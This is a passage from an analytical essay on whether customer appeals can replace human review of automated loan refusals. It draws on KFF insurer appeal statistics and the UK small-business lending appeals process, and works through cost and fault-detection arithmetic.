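Appeals cost little to review. Suppose the lender refuses 3,800 small loans a day and 1% of the 3,610 applicants it rightly refused also appeal. It then receives about 46 appeals a day, of which 21% are justified, compared with an error rate of 2% among all small loans. One reviewer can handle nearly all of them, and the total cost is about €365 a day. Appeals are therefore an efficient way to choose cases for human review, but they miss nearly all the applicants who were wrongly refused.

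### Who appeals and how often they win

Public data on appeals against automated loan refusals are scarce. The closest large-scale figures come from American health insurers, which also refuse many requests, partly by using software. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, has compiled the figures for 2023.

| | Refusals that people appeal | Appeals that succeed | All refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
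| Plans sold on HealthCare.gov (claims) | Under 1% | 44% | Under 0.5% |
| Medicare Advantage (requests for approval before treatment) | 11.7% | 81.7%, at least in part | About 10% |

The last column counts all refusals, including correct ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the lender's 3%. Still, an assumed appeal rate of 5% looks reasonable, and perhaps high for a €600 loan. A patient who needs an operation has much more reason to appeal than a loan applicant, and often gets help with the forms from a doctor's office.

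The 81.7% of appeals that succeeded may not be typical of all refusals, because people with good evidence are more likely to appeal. Insurers also reverse some refusals because the doctor sends a missing document, and in those cases the original refusal may not have been a mistake. Still, at least some of the 88% of refusals that nobody appealed would probably have been reversed on appeal.

Britain's largest banks set a useful precedent in 2011, when they began letting small businesses appeal refused loans. An outside reviewer, Russel Griggs, checked the process. In the first year, the banks reversed their decisions in about 40% of appeals. Most of the lending decisions were less automated than the example lender's, and a business owner can probably argue with a bank more easily than someone short of rent money can.

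Many people don't know that they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, most insured adults were unsure whether they had a legal right to appeal a refusal or thought they had none. Others may be ashamed of being refused, lack the time to appeal, or apply to another lender instead, which may be quicker. A lender can raise the appeal rate by putting an appeal button in the refusal notice instead of a postal address, though it has little commercial reason to.

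### What a cluster of successful appeals reveals

Appeals are more useful as evidence about the system than as a remedy for individuals. Suppose a fault makes the software misread payslips from one payroll company and wrongly refuse an extra 190 small loans a day. At the usual rates, successful appeals rise from about six a day to 11 or 12. An alarm set at 35 successful appeals in four days has about a 95% chance of detecting the fault and a 1% chance of a false alarm. An audit of 200 cases a day needed 15 days to find a fault of this size.

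The comparison overstates the advantage of appeals, because customers take time to write. If most of them wait a week or more, appeals alert the lender about as late as the audit does. The lender can recover some of that time by recording the cause of each successful appeal. Six misread salaries in one day would stand out immediately if the normal rate were one a fortnight.

Once the lender knows the cause, it can help the customers who never appealed. If the fault has lasted ten days, it has produced 1,900 wrong refusals, and only about 57 applicants have won or will win an appeal. The lender can rerun every application with a payslip from that payroll company and write to the other 1,843 or so. Under British complaint rules, firms must look for the root causes of complaints, and where they find a recurring problem they should consider compensating customers who haven't complained.

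An absence of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are correct. Suppose recent immigrants account for 40 of the 190 daily wrong refusals, but only 1% of them appeal, compared with 6% of the other 150. Immigrants would then make up 21% of the people wrongly refused but about 4% of those who appeal. A manager who read only the appeals file would conclude that the software treated immigrants unusually well. The lender therefore has to review a sample of decisions about immigrants, as in an audit.

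Appeals can also mislead the people who adjust the model, because they reveal wrong refusals but not wrong approvals. A lender that loosened its cut-off after every run of successful appeals would gradually lend to more people who can't repay. It needs to weigh the appeals against its figures on loan defaults before changing the cut-off.

### Can a good appeal replace review beforehand?

The case for relying on appeals is strongest for small loans. Reviewing all 19,000 applications would cost far more than it saved, while an appeal costs the lender €8 and often concerns a real mistake. The customer also supplies outside information that reviewers usually lack. If the lender answers the same day, which is feasible for 46 cases, the applicant may be delayed by only an afternoon.

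But having a person check only the 3,800 refusals before they go out would be less expensive than reviewing every decision, and it is the fair comparison with appeals because customers can appeal only against refusals. About 5% of the refusals are wrong, and at the lender's usual figures each check would cost only about €1 more than it saves. Checking would break even if a wrong refusal did €346 of harm on average instead of €300. The average harm could easily be higher than that at a lender whose customers mostly borrow for emergencies, and such a lender should review its refusals even if its appeals work well.

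Appeals are a poor substitute for human review of large loans. Suppose that half of the 20 daily errors are wrong refusals. If all ten wrongly refused applicants appealed and six won, appeals would correct one more wrong refusal than the reviewers do, but the reviewers would also have stopped five bad loans. If 5% appealed and the same share won, the lender would correct one wrong refusal about every three days.

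Some harm also can't be undone by the time a customer appeals. Someone who has lost a flat to another buyer may be compensated for the cost of the survey, but won't get the flat back. A patient whose insurer approves treatment two months late may be even worse off. When a decision could cause such harm and there is time for a person to review it first, the right to appeal is a weak reason for skipping that review.

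The lender could correct many factual mistakes without an appeal if, before refusing anyone, it showed applicants the main figures it had read and asked whether they were right. If half of the 190 daily wrong refusals came from misread figures and 60% of those applicants spotted the mistake, the lender would correct 57 a day, about ten times as many as through appeals. Some applicants would lie, so an employee or a second program would have to check each correction against the documents. Asking would not help applicants whose figures are all correct but whom the model misjudges.
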